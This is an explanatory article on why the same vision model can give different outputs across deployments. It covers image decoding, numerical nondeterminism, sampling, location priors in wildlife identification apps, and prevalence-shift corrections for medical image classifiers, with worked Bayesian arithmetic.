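# Why a vision model can give different outputs for the same image in different deployments

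## What has to be equal before two outputs should be equal

A vision model takes in an image as an array of numbers and outputs a judgement about it, such as the name of an object, the probability of a disease or a written description. Hospitals, phone makers, conservation projects and web services install these models with their own cameras, software and settings. Each installation is a deployment, and two deployments can return different answers for the same image. Some of these differences come from associations a model has learned from data, such as cows with fields, while others come from file formats and rounding errors that leave those associations unchanged.

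Two deployments of the same vision model can give different outputs for the same image if they shift the model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes between image and answer) by different amounts. In *Context is All You Need*, Delanois, Joshi and colleagues (2026) gave a photograph of a cow on a beach to VGG19, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. The output was "French bulldog", with high confidence. The researchers then averaged the model's activations over six to eight pictures of farms and stored the average. Without altering the photograph or retraining the model, they shifted the cow picture's activations part of the way towards the farm average. The output changed to the correct answer, "ox", but only over a narrow range of shifts and with low confidence. A larger shift produced "barn".

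### What produces an output

Five components go into every output.

| Component | What it contains | How two deployments can differ in it |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel array | The numbers that reach the model after software has decoded, resized and normalised the image file | Another decoder or resizing method |
| Weights and stored statistics | The numbers that training fixed, plus averages and similar quantities that the system keeps for later use | Retraining, an update, another stored average |
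| Side information | Anything the system receives besides the picture, such as location, date, patient history or text | One system has the location, the other lacks it |
| Execution stack | The hardware, numerical precision and software that carry out the arithmetic | Another processor or software release |
| Decision rule | The step that turns scores into an answer or an action | Another threshold |

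The farm average in the cow example is a stored statistic. Many systems process images in groups, or batches, so other images can also affect the output. If the calculation uses the content of those images, they count as side information. If only their number matters, because it changes the order in which the hardware adds values, the difference belongs to the execution stack. *Reproducibility* (2026), a documentation page for the widely used machine-learning library PyTorch, says that fully reproducible results are not guaranteed across releases or platforms, and warns that results may differ between ordinary processors and graphics processors.

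A model gives each class a score, which is higher when the calculation favours that class more strongly. A probability is a score from 0 to 1 that users can read as a chance. Calibration is how well these probabilities match the facts. Of the images that a well-calibrated model gives an 80% probability of belonging to a class, about 80% belong to it. The decision rule compares the score with a decision threshold, and the system acts if the score is at or above it. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it doesn't flag. If two hospitals run the same model and get a score of 0.4 for the same patient, but the first recalls people at 0.3 and the second at 0.5, only the first will recall the patient.

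### Why a frozen expectation cannot separate two deployments

A learned prior is an expectation, taken from data, about what an image is likely to show before its own evidence is weighed. It is tempting to blame such priors directly when two deployments disagree. For a prior that sits in the weights, this cannot be the whole explanation:

1. A computation without randomness gives equal outputs whenever all its inputs are equal.
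2. A prior in frozen weights consists of the same numbers in every deployment that runs a copy of those weights.
3. That prior alone therefore cannot make two deployments differ. If their outputs differ, they differ in something else as well.

The prior can still help to decide whether a small difference elsewhere changes the answer, and the arithmetic for that comes below.

The first premise holds only if the list of inputs is complete. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), engineers at the AI company Thinking Machines sent a language model the same short request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, with random choice switched off, and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or pieces of words). They then differed on Feynman's birthplace, with 992 continuing "Queens, New York" and eight "New York City".

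The cause was server load. A busy server groups more requests together, the size of the group affects the order in which the processor adds numbers, and computer arithmetic rounds after each addition. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. After the engineers installed routines that keep the order fixed for any group size, all 1,000 texts were identical. This was a text model, but vision models also depend on large matrix multiplications, the operation in which the order of addition changed. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of graphics processors can also change the output, and describes how a rounding difference in an early token can grow into a different chain of reasoning.

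This evidence is consistent with the premise, because the load was an input that nobody had counted. A few operations do contradict the premise as stated. On a graphics processor, some routines add up contributions in whatever order the processor's cores finish, so the same program with the same inputs can give different results. PyTorch has a setting that substitutes deterministic routines where they exist and stops the program with an error where they do not.

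### Answers drawn at random

Many systems are random by design. A vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it often picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. When the choice is random, equal inputs give each answer the same probability, but the answer can still vary between runs.

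If a deployment can give different answers to the same request, two deployments could disagree by chance alone. Repeating an identical request within one deployment and counting how often the answer changes gives a baseline for judging any difference between deployments.

The baseline variation between runs of an identical request can be zero or large. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) treats captions under greedy decoding as deterministic, and had to turn sampling on to get any variation between repeated trials. Reasoning models vary more because they sample an internal train of thought before they answer. In *A Deterministic Evidence Layer for Vision-Language Autism Screening from Naturalistic Home Video* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 73.0% accuracy over five runs of an identical request, with 7 points between its best and worst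 run. Gemini 3.1 Pro's verdict changed between runs on 7 to 16 of 43 clips (16.3% to 37.2%), depending on the configuration. These were yes-or-no verdicts on videos, near a boundary where such instability concentrates, so answers about a sharp photograph of a bus would probably vary less.

How much a model's accuracy varies between runs depends on the type of picture. *Seeing Is Believing?* (2026), a test built on visual illusions and anomalies, includes five runs of OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025. Across those runs, o3's accuracy ranged from 30.77% to 40.17% on one category of picture, but only from 91.36% to 93.21% on another. A baseline for this variation measured on easy pictures is therefore a poor guide to the variation on hard ones.

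If a clinic's system changes its own answer on 10% of images between runs, and also disagrees with a second clinic's system on 10%, the disagreement gives no reason to look for a difference between the clinics. If neither system ever changes its own answer, a single image on which they disagree shows that one of the five components differs. An operator who controls the software can check more directly by fixing the seed, which is the number that the generator of "random" draws starts from. With a fixed seed, an otherwise deterministic program repeats the same draws in the same environment, so the seed becomes one more input to hold equal.

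### How a prior changes an answer

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for combining an expectation with evidence, is simplest in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are how many times more probable class A is than class B before anyone looks at the image. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable these pixels would be if the image showed A than if it showed B, so it measures the evidence from the image. Multiplying the two gives the posterior odds, which convert into a posterior probability.

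If the evidence in an image favours A over B by 4 to 1 and the prior odds are even, the posterior odds are 4 to 1 and the probability of A is 4/5, or 80%. If A is rare, with prior odds of 1 to 10, the posterior odds are 4 to 10 and the probability of A is 4/14, or about 29%. The better answer changes from A to B, although the image and its evidence are the same. The evidence would have to favour A by 10 to 1 to make the two equally likely.

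A frozen prior can contribute to different outputs even when both deployments share it. Suppose the prior odds for class A are 1 to 10 in both deployments, and a slight difference in image preparation makes the evidence for A 11 to 1 in one and 9 to 1 in the other. The posterior odds are then 1.1 and 0.9, or probabilities of 52% and 47%, so the deployments name different classes. With even prior odds, the same evidence would have given 92% and 90%, and both would have named A. The difference came from image preparation, but the shared prior made the decision margin, the gap between the scores of the two leading classes, small enough for that difference to change the output.

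Most networks learn to output something close to a posterior probability directly, rather than multiplying a likelihood by a prior as a separate step. Their output therefore already reflects the make-up of their training data. How easily someone can find or change a prior depends on where it is stored.

Class frequencies, such as the prevalence of a disease, are the easiest to handle because a system can store them as a short list of numbers. An operator can replace the list for a new region or clinic without changing the model's weights.

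Linking context to class requires a more complex system. In *Using the Forest to See the Trees*, Torralba, Murphy and Freeman (2010) built a car detector that first summarised the whole picture in 384 numbers describing its coarse texture and layout. The system used this summary to estimate the type of scene, which gave the likely number of cars, and to predict their vertical position directly. It then used Bayes' rule to combine these expectations with the scores of an ordinary detector that looked at one patch at a time. This gave less weight to confident detections in unlikely places and more weight to weak detections in likely ones. False alarms also gained weight if they fell where a car was plausible.

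In this system, the prior probability that a highway scene contained no car was 60%, because the training collection held many photographs of empty roads. That figure is specific to the collection, so a camera above a busy motorway would need a different one.

Associations stored in the weights are the hardest to inspect, since no weight is labeled "beach" or "farm". Delanois and colleagues could only probe them from outside. When they subtracted an average of beach pictures and added an average of farm pictures, the network answered "ox" over a wider range of shifts and with more confidence. An average of city pictures did not produce the right label at any strength. This suggests that the setting contributed to the original error, though one cow is weak evidence for how the network works in general. In their larger tests, on wildlife images and on a mixture of photographs, art, cartoons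 and sketches, the best settings raised average accuracy by about 10%, but choosing those settings required knowing the kind of image in advance.

### What counts as the same image

In the loosest, everyday sense, two photographs of one scene taken a second apart are "the same picture". They are different inputs to a model, because the light, sensor noise and framing have all shifted a little, so even a deterministic model may give different outputs for them.

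The case is harder when the same patch of pixels appears in two different scenes. *Contextual vision* (Torralba, Murphy and colleagues, 2004) prints one dark blob in two pictures, and it looks like a car in one and an ash tray in the other. In the 2010 demonstration, Torralba and colleagues made a single blob look like a plate, a bottle, a phone, a car, a pedestrian and a shoe, rotating it in some of the pictures.

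These demonstrations used human viewers, but Torralba and Sinha (2001), in *Contextual Priming for Object Detection*, gave the effect a form that a machine can use. They separated image measurements of the object's own region from those of its surroundings. The surroundings supply a prior for which objects are likely, where and at what size, and the object's region supplies the evidence that updates it. Their viewers mistook a blurred car for a pedestrian when it was rotated 90 degrees, but recognised it correctly when the picture was sharp. The weaker the evidence, the more the decision depends on the prior, as the odds arithmetic would predict. *The role of context in object recognition* (Oliva and Torralba, 2007) draws the same conclusion for objects that are small, partly hidden or camouflaged.

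They also report a dissenting view from Andrew Hollingworth and John Henderson, who proposed that people perceive an object independently of its scene, and that the scene only biases the answer they give. The review leaves this dispute about human vision unresolved. The dispute doesn't affect the comparison of deployments, because a model receives the whole array, so two scenes that share a patch are still different inputs.

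Two deployments can start from the same image file and still give the model different pixels. A JPEG file stores a picture in compressed form, and software has to reconstruct the pixels from it. Some libraries use a faster approximation of the reconstruction formula, and small errors differ between libraries. *SysNoise* (2023) measured the effect on ResNet-50, a common image classifier, trained on pictures decoded with the Pillow library. The model classified 76.43% of the test images correctly when Pillow decoded them, practically the same share with OpenCV, and 75.31% with FFmpeg. Its answer must have changed between Pillow and FFmpeg for at least 1.1% of the images, and for more if some errors also became correct answers. Equal files are therefore a weaker condition than equal pixel arrays, which matters for interpreting a later experiment that used equal files on five phones.

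Re-saving an image at another JPEG quality produces a different file that looks the same. People can hardly see the change at quality settings above 70, but *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile* (2025) reports that it could reorder vision-language models with close scores. Traces of such processing can also act as clues to an image's class. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (2025) describes a classifier that labels each image by its nearest neighbours in a network's internal representation. For some networks, the classifier's accuracy changed considerably when the processing of the comparison images correlated with their class. JPEG compression had the largest effect, ahead of sharpening and resizing.

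Many vision-language models also cut an image into tiles and choose the number of tiles from its dimensions. A one-pixel change in height can cross a threshold and change the tile layout. *Reading Right, Answering Wrong* (2026) therefore tests the effects of layout and image content separately, changing one while holding the other fixed.

Two inputs are identical in the strict sense only if their pixel arrays are equal. *Certified Interface Aliases* (2026) presents pairs of pictures that a person can tell apart at full size, and that have different correct answers, but that become exactly the same array once standard software shrinks them. The model then receives the same input for both pictures, and the paper proves that no later check on the language side can recover the difference. Establishing that two deployments received the same input requires comparing the arrays number by number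 at the point where they enter the model.

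## A wildlife photograph identified with its location

An image classifier can give the same photograph of a toad two different names if one deployment also receives the location where it was taken, even though the pixels and weights are the same in both. In 2019, iNaturalist, a website and app where people share and identify wildlife sightings, ran a web version and a smaller mobile version of its model. According to iNaturalist's *Vision Model Updates*, both came from the same training run but could give slightly different results, because compression had changed the mobile version and the web version could give more weight to species that people had recorded nearby.

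### Multiplying an image model by a location model

Many identification systems use one model for the picture and another for the place, and multiply their outputs. Thomas Berg and colleagues did this for birds in 2014, with a map divided into blocks of space and time. Mac Aodha, Cole and Perona (2019), in *Presence-Only Geographical Priors for Fine-Grained Image Classification*, replaced the blocks with a small neural network that takes longitude, latitude and day of the year, and outputs a score between 0 and 1 for every species.

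Let y be the species, I the image, and x the place and date. The system needs P(y | I, x), the probability of the species given both. Bayes' rule gives:

P(y | I, x) = P(I, x | y) P(y) / P(I, x)

The rest of the derivation takes four steps:

1. Assume that image and location are independent for any given species. Then P(I, x | y) = P(I | y) P(x | y).
2. Apply Bayes' rule to each factor, so that P(I | y) = P(y | I) P(I) / P(y) and P(x | y) = P(y | x) P(x) / P(y).
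3. Substitute these and drop every factor that is the same for all species. This leaves P(y | I, x) ∝ P(y | I) P(y | x) / P(y), where ∝ means "is proportional to".
4. Assume that all species are equally common overall. P(y) is then the same for all of them and drops out too, leaving P(y | I, x) ∝ P(y | I) P(y | x).

The system multiplies the two outputs for each species and rescales the products so that they add up to 1.

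Mac Aodha and colleagues illustrate the idea with the common (or European) toad and the spiny toad, which look alike but live in largely different parts of Europe. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the classifier gives a photograph 0.6 for common toad and 0.4 for spiny toad. At a place where the location model gives 0.9 and 0.1, the products are 0.54 and 0.04, so the common toad gets 0.54/0.58, or 93%. At a place where it gives 0.2 and 0.8, the products are 0.12 and 0.32, so the common toad gets 0.12/0.44, or 27%. A deployment without the location would output 60%, because every species then gets an equal prior, which leaves the classifier's output unchanged.

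### When the assumptions fail

Some species appear more often than others in collections of photographs. A classifier trained on far more common toads than spiny toads already favours the common toad, and a location model with the same imbalance favours it again. Dividing by P(y) removes this double counting. If the location model gives true local frequencies, the right P(y) is the species' share of the classifier's training photographs. Suppose three quarters of the toad photographs in that training set showed common toads. At the first place, the scores become 0.6 × 0.9 / 0.75 = 0.72 for the common toad and 0.4 × 0.1 / 0.25 = 0.16 for the spiny toad, and the common toad's probability falls from 93% to 82%.

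The independence assumption fails if the background reveals the region. Mac Aodha and colleagues acknowledge this but assume independence anyway. In *Geo-Aware Networks for Fine-Grained Recognition* (2019), Chu, Potetz and colleagues point out that multiplication then counts the location twice. For example, a toad might fit both species equally well, and the classifier might give the common toad 0.9 only because the vegetation is typical of its range. If the location model also gives 0.9, the product rule returns 99%, although the location is the only evidence and supports just 90%.

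Cropping the picture to the animal removes most of the background. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) tested a classifier for African wildlife that works on such crops. Its accuracy was between 89.4% and 91.3% in desert, savanna and woodland, which suggests that it did not rely on the background of any one habitat. A location prior should add mostly new information to a classifier like this.

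### Learning a range from sightings alone

A complete survey of a place records which species are absent as well as which are present. These surveys take a lot of work, because someone has to search hard enough to be confident that a species isn't there. Most public wildlife records are presence-only, meaning that someone reported a species they saw but nobody recorded which species were absent.

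Mac Aodha and colleagues trained their network on presence-only records by treating missing records as absences. Each sighting raises the score of the recorded species at that place and date and lowers the score of every other species there. Training also lowers scores at a randomly chosen place and date. With 8,142 species, each sighting raises one score and lowers 8,141, so the researchers multiplied the weight of the increase by the number of species. Training on one place also changes the scores of similar places, which lets the network fill in the areas between sightings.

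If nobody has recorded a species in a region, training only lowers its score there, and the score approaches 0. Mac Aodha and colleagues call this "a very strong assumption", but accept it because it lets the prior aggressively reduce the classifier's wrong answers.

Because sightings get extra weight, the score reflects whether a species is present more than how often it is seen. In a simplified calculation that ignores the random places, the best score for a species that makes up a share p of local sightings is Cp / (Cp + 1 − p), where C is the number of species. With 8,142 species, one that accounts for 1 in 100 sightings would score 0.99, and one that accounts for 1 in 1,000 would still score 0.89. The location model therefore penalises a moderately rare local species only slightly, but almost rules out an unrecorded one.

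Sightings also depend on where people go with cameras. The photographers in the training data were concentrated in North America, Europe and New Zealand. Mac Aodha and colleagues argue that this may not matter much if the pictures to be identified come from similar places and dates. Their argument is reasonable for a photo-sharing app, where the prior has to predict what users will photograph, but less convincing for automatic cameras or for regions with few users.

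*Spatial Implicit Neural Representations for Global-Scale Species Mapping* (2023) compares ways of training location models on presence-only records, and tests the models both as range maps and as aids to image classifiers. Zhu, Lange and Hamilton (2025), in *Investigating Different Geo Priors for Image Classification*, report that what makes a location model a good prior may differ from what makes it an accurate range map. They also varied the treatment of species that the location model doesn't cover. Choosing a factor to multiply these species' image scores by is awkward, because even a factor of 1, which leaves the scores unchanged, favours them over every species in the model, whose factors are all below 1.

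### How much location improves accuracy

Mac Aodha and colleagues combined their location model with InceptionV3, a standard image classifier of the time. The table gives the percentage of images for which the top answer was correct.

| Test collection | Classes | Image only | With location and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist 2018, validation images | 8,142 species | 60.20 | 72.68 |
| iNaturalist 2017, validation images | 5,089 species | 63.27 | 69.60 |
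| NABirds, simulated locations | 555 kinds of bird | 76.08 | 81.50 |
| BirdSnap, simulated locations | 500 bird species | 70.07 | 79.58 |
| BirdSnap, real locations | 500 bird species | 70.07 | 71.84 |
| YFCC100M-GEO100, no dates | 100 everyday categories | 50.15 | 50.70 |

Location helped little with everyday categories, such as "band" and "ipod", because most of them occur almost everywhere. Date added little on average, and accuracy on iNaturalist 2018 was 72.41% without it. Location still helped when the classifier was stronger. With larger input pictures, the classifier alone reached 66.18% on iNaturalist 2018, and adding the location model raised this to 77.49%.

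The simulated results deserve less weight. To simulate locations, the researchers gave each picture the location of a sighting of the same species from eBird, a database of bird records. This made image and location independent within each species, so the product rule's main assumption was guaranteed to hold. The real BirdSnap locations produced a gain of less than two points, but about 40% of those images had no location.

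### Lists of permitted species

A simpler method rules out every species that is not on a local list. Chu and colleagues at Google compared such a list with a prior based on counts. For each test picture, they collected the training sightings within a chosen radius. The list included every species sighted at least once and treated them all equally, while the count-based prior multiplied each species' score by its share of the sightings.

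On iNaturalist pictures, the classifier alone was right 70.1% of the time. Both methods worked best with a radius of 100 miles, where the list raised accuracy to 72.6% but the count-based prior lowered it to 69.4%. Both exclude species with no sightings within the radius, so the difference comes from the prior weighting the remaining species by their counts. Chu and colleagues say the weighting probably lowered accuracy because species were more evenly distributed in the test pictures than in the training sightings.

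Their best method, at 79.0%, trained a network to add a location score to the output of the frozen classifier. Because the scores are on a logarithmic scale, adding them is equivalent to multiplying odds, so the method is close to the product rule. Unlike the product rule, the network learns only the correction that the classifier's output still needs, which avoids counting a revealing background twice. Training with location also raised a compact classifier designed for phones from 59.6% to 72.2%, above the large classifier without location.

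Hard lists remain in use. *Tile-Based ViT Inference with Visual-Cluster Priors for Zero-Shot Multi-Species Plant Identification* (2025) reduced 7,806 candidate plant species to the 4,981 with records in France, Spain, Italy or Switzerland before identifying plants in southwestern Europe. *Multi-Scale ViT Inference with Habitat-Fit Priors and kNN Retrieval* (2026) uses a softer rule. It applies no geographic penalty to a species with at least 40 training records within 250 km, and it multiplies the probability of a species with no records there by a fixed floor value. Strong image evidence can still outweigh this penalty, which is impossible when a list has removed the species.

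### A species outside its recorded range

Suppose an exotic animal has escaped from a collection, and a classifier gives it a probability of 0.95 and a similar native species 0.05. The local priors are 0.001 for the exotic species and 0.999 for the native one. Multiplying each probability by its prior gives 0.00095 and 0.04995, so the probability of the correct answer falls from 95% to about 2%. The classifier would have to give the exotic species 99.9% to make the two equally likely.

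That 2% may be correct. If the prior is accurate, native animals that look exotic outnumber real exotics by about 53 to 1 among photographs with this evidence. But if the escaped animals have bred and now account for 5% of the local population of the two species, the prior is out of date. The same photograph should then give 50%, but a deployment with the old prior still reports 2%.

Records from unusual locations are mostly errors, as iNaturalist found when it introduced its Geomodel, a neural network that predicts species from location, in September 2023. iNaturalist ranked 2.1 million dragonfly records by how unusual their locations were and asked a specialist to check the top 223, of which 197 (88%) were misidentifications. The other 26 included a slaty skimmer that extended the species' known range into Colorado, and some records that were unusual only by the Geomodel's estimate. In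 a similar check of hoverflies, 267 of the 365 most unusual records (73%) were wrong.

A system that suppresses unusual species will therefore prevent many errors, but it can also hide the records that matter most to people who monitor invasive species. iNaturalist's *Using the Geomodel to Highlight Unusual Observations* gives the arrival of Joro spiders in Boston as an example of a real discovery among the errors. *Investigating key drivers influencing AI-based detection and identification of plants* explains that detecting invasive plants early costs less than removing them later, and that early detection increasingly depends on public sightings.

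### How current services use location

iNaturalist uses its Geomodel in two ways. The predicted probability of each species at the location weights the image model's suggestions. A threshold on the same prediction then decides which species count as "expected nearby". According to iNaturalist's *What does "Expected Nearby" mean?*, the service by default shows only similar-looking species that it expects nearby, and shows species from anywhere if there are none. An escaped animal can therefore appear in the suggestions if nothing local resembles it, but a single local look-alike is enough to remove it from the default list.

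In iNaturalist's own test in 2023, the top suggestion was correct 75% of the time from the image alone, 83% with an older grid of local sightings and 87% with the Geomodel. Climate Change AI's *Mapping Species From Crowdsourced Data Using Machine Learning* (2023) gives a similar improvement, from 75% to 82%, on images of 40,000 species. The "expected nearby" filter kept the correct species in 94 of 100 cases. This is an average over all records, so the filter probably removes the correct species more than 6% of the time when that species is outside its recorded range.

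These accuracy figures may also be somewhat too high. In a comment on the Geomodel announcement, one user doubted that anyone could reliably tell California's three *Pseudacris* tree frogs apart by appearance, but noted that nearly all identifications matched a published range map. If people choose labels by location, the output of a model that also uses location will match those labels whether or not they are correct.

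The Geomodel can also make the opposite error, predicting species where they don't live. Soon after its release, users found that it predicted two South American owls in Antarctica. It also predicted South African proteas in California and Australia, because iNaturalist trained it on captive and cultivated organisms as well as wild ones. That choice could help someone photographing a garden plant or an animal that has escaped from a local collection.

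Sightings of newly arrived species affect the prior only after retraining. *Updated computer vision model and geomodel with over 1,000 new taxa* (loarie, 2026), a post on iNaturalist's blog, announced models released on 7 January 2026 and trained on data exported on 16 November 2025, so sightings from the seven weeks in between had no influence on them. To get around this problem, one contributor to the iNaturalist forum thread *Better use of location in Computer Vision suggestions* proposed also showing non-local species, with a note about where they usually live.

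Other apps combine images and locations differently. *Boosting biodiversity monitoring using smartphone-driven, rapidly accumulating community-sourced data* describes how Biome, a Japanese app, first uses the image to choose a broad group of species and also uses location and time to list candidates. Flora Incognita, a plant app from Germany, adds soil type, land cover and season. Wanigasinghe, Haughland and colleagues (2026) compared Flora Incognita with iNaturalist on 5,291 photographs of 119 plant species in Alberta, Canada, in *Evaluating species identification apps as a tool for small plot-based surveys*. Flora Incognita identified 79.2% correctly and iNaturalist 66.5%. The apps also differ in their image models and training data, so the gap is weak evidence about the effect of location.

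In the Alberta test, the photographs were tagged with their locations, but iNaturalist's programming interface did not read the tags, so the researchers had to extract the coordinates and send them separately. Two programs could therefore submit the same file to the same service and get different answers because only one sent the coordinates.

Google's *SpeciesNet*, which identifies animals in photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, strictly limits which species it can report in each country, or in each state in the United States. If users leave the country out, the software might report a kangaroo in a photograph from England. If they supply it and the most likely species isn't allowed there, the software reports a broader permitted group, such as the family. The output file also keeps the classifier's original top five predictions, so an escaped kangaroo could still appear there, but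 a biologist who reads only the final answer would miss it.

The lists can contain mistakes. In December 2025, *Taxonomy geofence update* (agentmorris, 2025) corrected several mistakes that users had reported. This was the first revision since SpeciesNet's release, and it did not change the code that processes images. Two deployments with the same weights, photograph and country code can therefore name different animals if only one has installed the new list.

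## A medical image read where the disease is common or rare

Two clinics can run the same classifier on the same X-ray, report different probabilities of disease, and both be right. If 10% of the patients at one clinic have the disease and only 1% at the other, the same shadow is more often a false alarm at the second clinic. Prevalence shift is a difference between how common a disease is in a model's training data and how common it is where a clinic uses the model. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) lists the season and the way researchers select patients for a study among the common causes of prevalence shift.

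### Why a probability holds at only one prevalence

Medical training sets often contain a much higher proportion of patients with a disease than clinics treat. In a case-control study, for example, researchers may recruit equal numbers of people with and without the disease. A model trained on those images learns to make predictions as if half of all patients had it.

Suppose this model outputs 90% for a certain kind of image and is well calibrated on its training data. Images of this kind must then be nine times as common among ill people as among healthy ones, for example occurring in 45 of every 100 ill people and 5 of every 100 healthy people. A clinic with a prevalence of 1% examines 10,000 patients, of whom 100 are ill and 9,900 are healthy. Such images will come from 45 ill patients and 495 healthy ones, so the probability of disease is 45/540, or about 8%, but the model still outputs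 90%.

### The correction

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, describe a correction that leaves the model's weights alone. The operator multiplies the output for each class by the new prevalence of that class divided by its old prevalence, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

corrected P(class | image) ∝ output for the class × (new prevalence / old prevalence)

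The formula follows from Bayes' rule. Dividing by the old prevalence removes the prior the model learned from its training data, as it did for the common toads in the location example. Multiplying by the new prevalence then applies the correct prior.

The table applies the correction to an output of 90% from a model trained at a prevalence of 50%.

| Prevalence at the clinic | Factor for disease | Factor for no disease | Products | Corrected probability of disease |
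|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 0.90 and 0.10 | 90% |
| 10% | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.18 and 0.18 | 50% |
| 1% | 0.02 | 1.98 | 0.018 and 0.198 | 8% |

Clinics where 10% and 1% of patients have the disease will therefore report 50% and 8% for the same image and model weights if both apply the correction, and neither has made an error. Without the correction, both will report 90% and be wrong, so agreement between deployments is a poor sign of accuracy when their patients differ.

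### The same correction as a change of threshold

When there are only two classes, a clinic can get the same decisions by leaving the outputs alone and moving the decision threshold. In terms of odds, the correction multiplies every output by one constant, r, which is the new prior odds divided by the old prior odds. Suppose the clinic wants to act whenever the corrected probability is at least t. Then:

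1. The corrected odds are r × the original odds.
2. The clinic acts if r × the original odds ≥ t / (1 − t).
3. That is the same as acting if the original odds ≥ t / (1 − t) / r.

When prevalence drops from 50% to 10%, r is 1/9. A threshold of 0.5 on the corrected probability then corresponds to original odds of 9, or a threshold of 0.9 on the uncorrected output. At 1% prevalence, the uncorrected threshold is 0.99. A clinic that acts at a corrected probability of 0.3, because a missed case does more harm than a false alarm, would set the uncorrected threshold at about 0.79 for a prevalence of 10%.

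Both routes flag the same patients, but only the first gives the doctor a probability that is correct for the clinic. A clinic has to avoid using both at once. If one engineer corrects the outputs for a prevalence of 10% and another raises the threshold to 0.9 for the same reason, the system will flag a patient only when the original output is at least 98.8%.

With three or more classes, the correction is no longer equivalent to a single threshold, because the corrected probability of one class depends on how the model divides the remaining probability among the others. For example, three conditions might be equally common in training, while at a new clinic A accounts for a third of patients, B for a fifteenth and C for three fifths. Their factors are then 1, 0.2 and 1.8. The corrected probability of A is 83% for an image that gets 50% for A and 50% for B, but 36% for one that gets 50% for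 A and 50% for C. Since the original output for A is the same in both cases, no threshold on it can separate the two images.

### Estimating prevalence without labels

A clinic that installs a classifier often doesn't know how common the disease is among its patients, since finding out would mean diagnosing a large sample of them by other means. Saerens and colleagues compare two ways to estimate this prevalence from the classifier's outputs on unlabelled images.

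The older method uses the classifier's known error rates. Suppose that in testing it flagged 90% of ill people and 20% of healthy people, and that it flags 27% of patients at the new clinic. If p is the prevalence there, 0.27 = 0.9p + 0.2(1 − p), which gives p = 10%.

The second method, which Saerens and colleagues introduced, is an instance of a general statistical procedure called expectation-maximisation, or EM. It repeats two steps:

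1. Correct every output with the current estimate of the prevalence, starting from the training prevalence.
2. Average the corrected probabilities over all patients and use the average as the next estimate.

For instance, suppose a model trained at 50% prevalence outputs a 90% probability of disease for 18 of a clinic's 100 images and 10% for the other 82. The first new estimate of prevalence is the average output, 24.4%. Correcting the outputs with this estimate and averaging again gives 16.2%. Repeating these steps gives 13.2%, then 11.7%, and the estimates settle at 10%. Saerens and Decaestecker (2022) recall in *The old EM algorithm for quantification learning* that the method grew out of a project to label the pixels of remote-sensing images by land cover. The shares of forest, farmland and town vary between these images, and nobody knows them beforehand.

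The 2002 paper tests the method on three medical data sets. The researchers trained 100 small neural networks on each, using equal numbers of the two classes, then applied them to test sets in which one class made up 20% of the examples.

| Data set | Prevalence estimated by EM (true value 20%) | Accuracy without correction | Accuracy with the EM estimate | Accuracy with the true prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
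| Diabetes | 24.8% | 67.4% | 76.3% | 78.3% |
| Breast cancer | 18.0% | 91.3% | 92.0% | 92.6% |
| Liver disorders | 24.6% | 68.0% | 75.7% | 79.1% |

The gain was small for breast cancer, where the networks already separated the classes well. All three data sets consist of a few measurements per patient rather than images. The researchers created the shift by leaving out cases from one class, so they could be fairly sure that nothing else had changed.

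Estimates of the prevalence can also be consistently too high or too low. On an artificial data set with a true prevalence of 10%, EM gave 14.7% on average and the older method 18.1%, both too close to the training prevalence of 50%. Correcting an original output of 90% with the 14.7% estimate gives 61%, while the true prevalence would give 50%. When the prevalence had not changed, the correction lowered accuracy from 87.0% to 86.9%. The researchers therefore recommend using a statistical test to check whether the prevalence has changed, and correcting the outputs only if it has.

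EM also relies on the model's probabilities being close to accurate on its training population. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) points out that classifiers' probabilities generally are not. An overconfident model can therefore produce a wrong prevalence estimate, which the correction then applies to every patient.

### Thirty medical tasks

In *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment*, Godau and colleagues (2025) studied 30 medical image-classification tasks and found that ignoring a change in prevalence can have severe consequences for calibration, the decision threshold and performance estimates. An earlier conference paper from the same project, *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023), criticized researchers for concentrating on new training methods and network designs while paying little attention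 to prevalence.

The arithmetic above accounts for the first two effects. When developers recalibrate a model on their own data, they match its probabilities to the prevalence in that data, and a threshold they tune on the same data is best only at that prevalence. Their performance estimates can also mislead, because several common measures depend on prevalence.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) show how much prevalence can affect the share of flagged X-rays that have pneumonia. They trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% had a pneumonia label. At each test site, they set the threshold to catch about 95% of the pneumonia cases. Of the X-rays the network flagged, 48.2% had pneumonia at Mount Sinai, compared with 1.4% at the National Institutes of Health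 (NIH) Clinical Center, where the prevalence was 1.2%. The network's specificity was also lower at the NIH, at 17.5% against 43.2%, but the lower prevalence accounted for most of the drop. Even with the Mount Sinai specificity, only about 2% of the flagged X-rays at the NIH would have had pneumonia.

Godau and colleagues propose a workflow that estimates the prevalence at the new site from unlabelled images and uses the estimate to adjust the trained classifier. They report that such estimates can be accurate and reliable, and that the workflow could lead to better decisions and more reliable performance estimates than current practice. Its main practical advantage is that the new site doesn't need to label any images. But without labels, the site can't directly check whether the adjustment has made its classifier worse.

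### Do diseased images look alike at every site?

The correction assumes that only prevalence changes. Ill patients at the new site must produce the same range of images as ill patients in the training data, and the same must hold for healthy patients at the two sites. In the example above, 45 of every 100 ill people at the second clinic would still have to produce the telltale kind of image.

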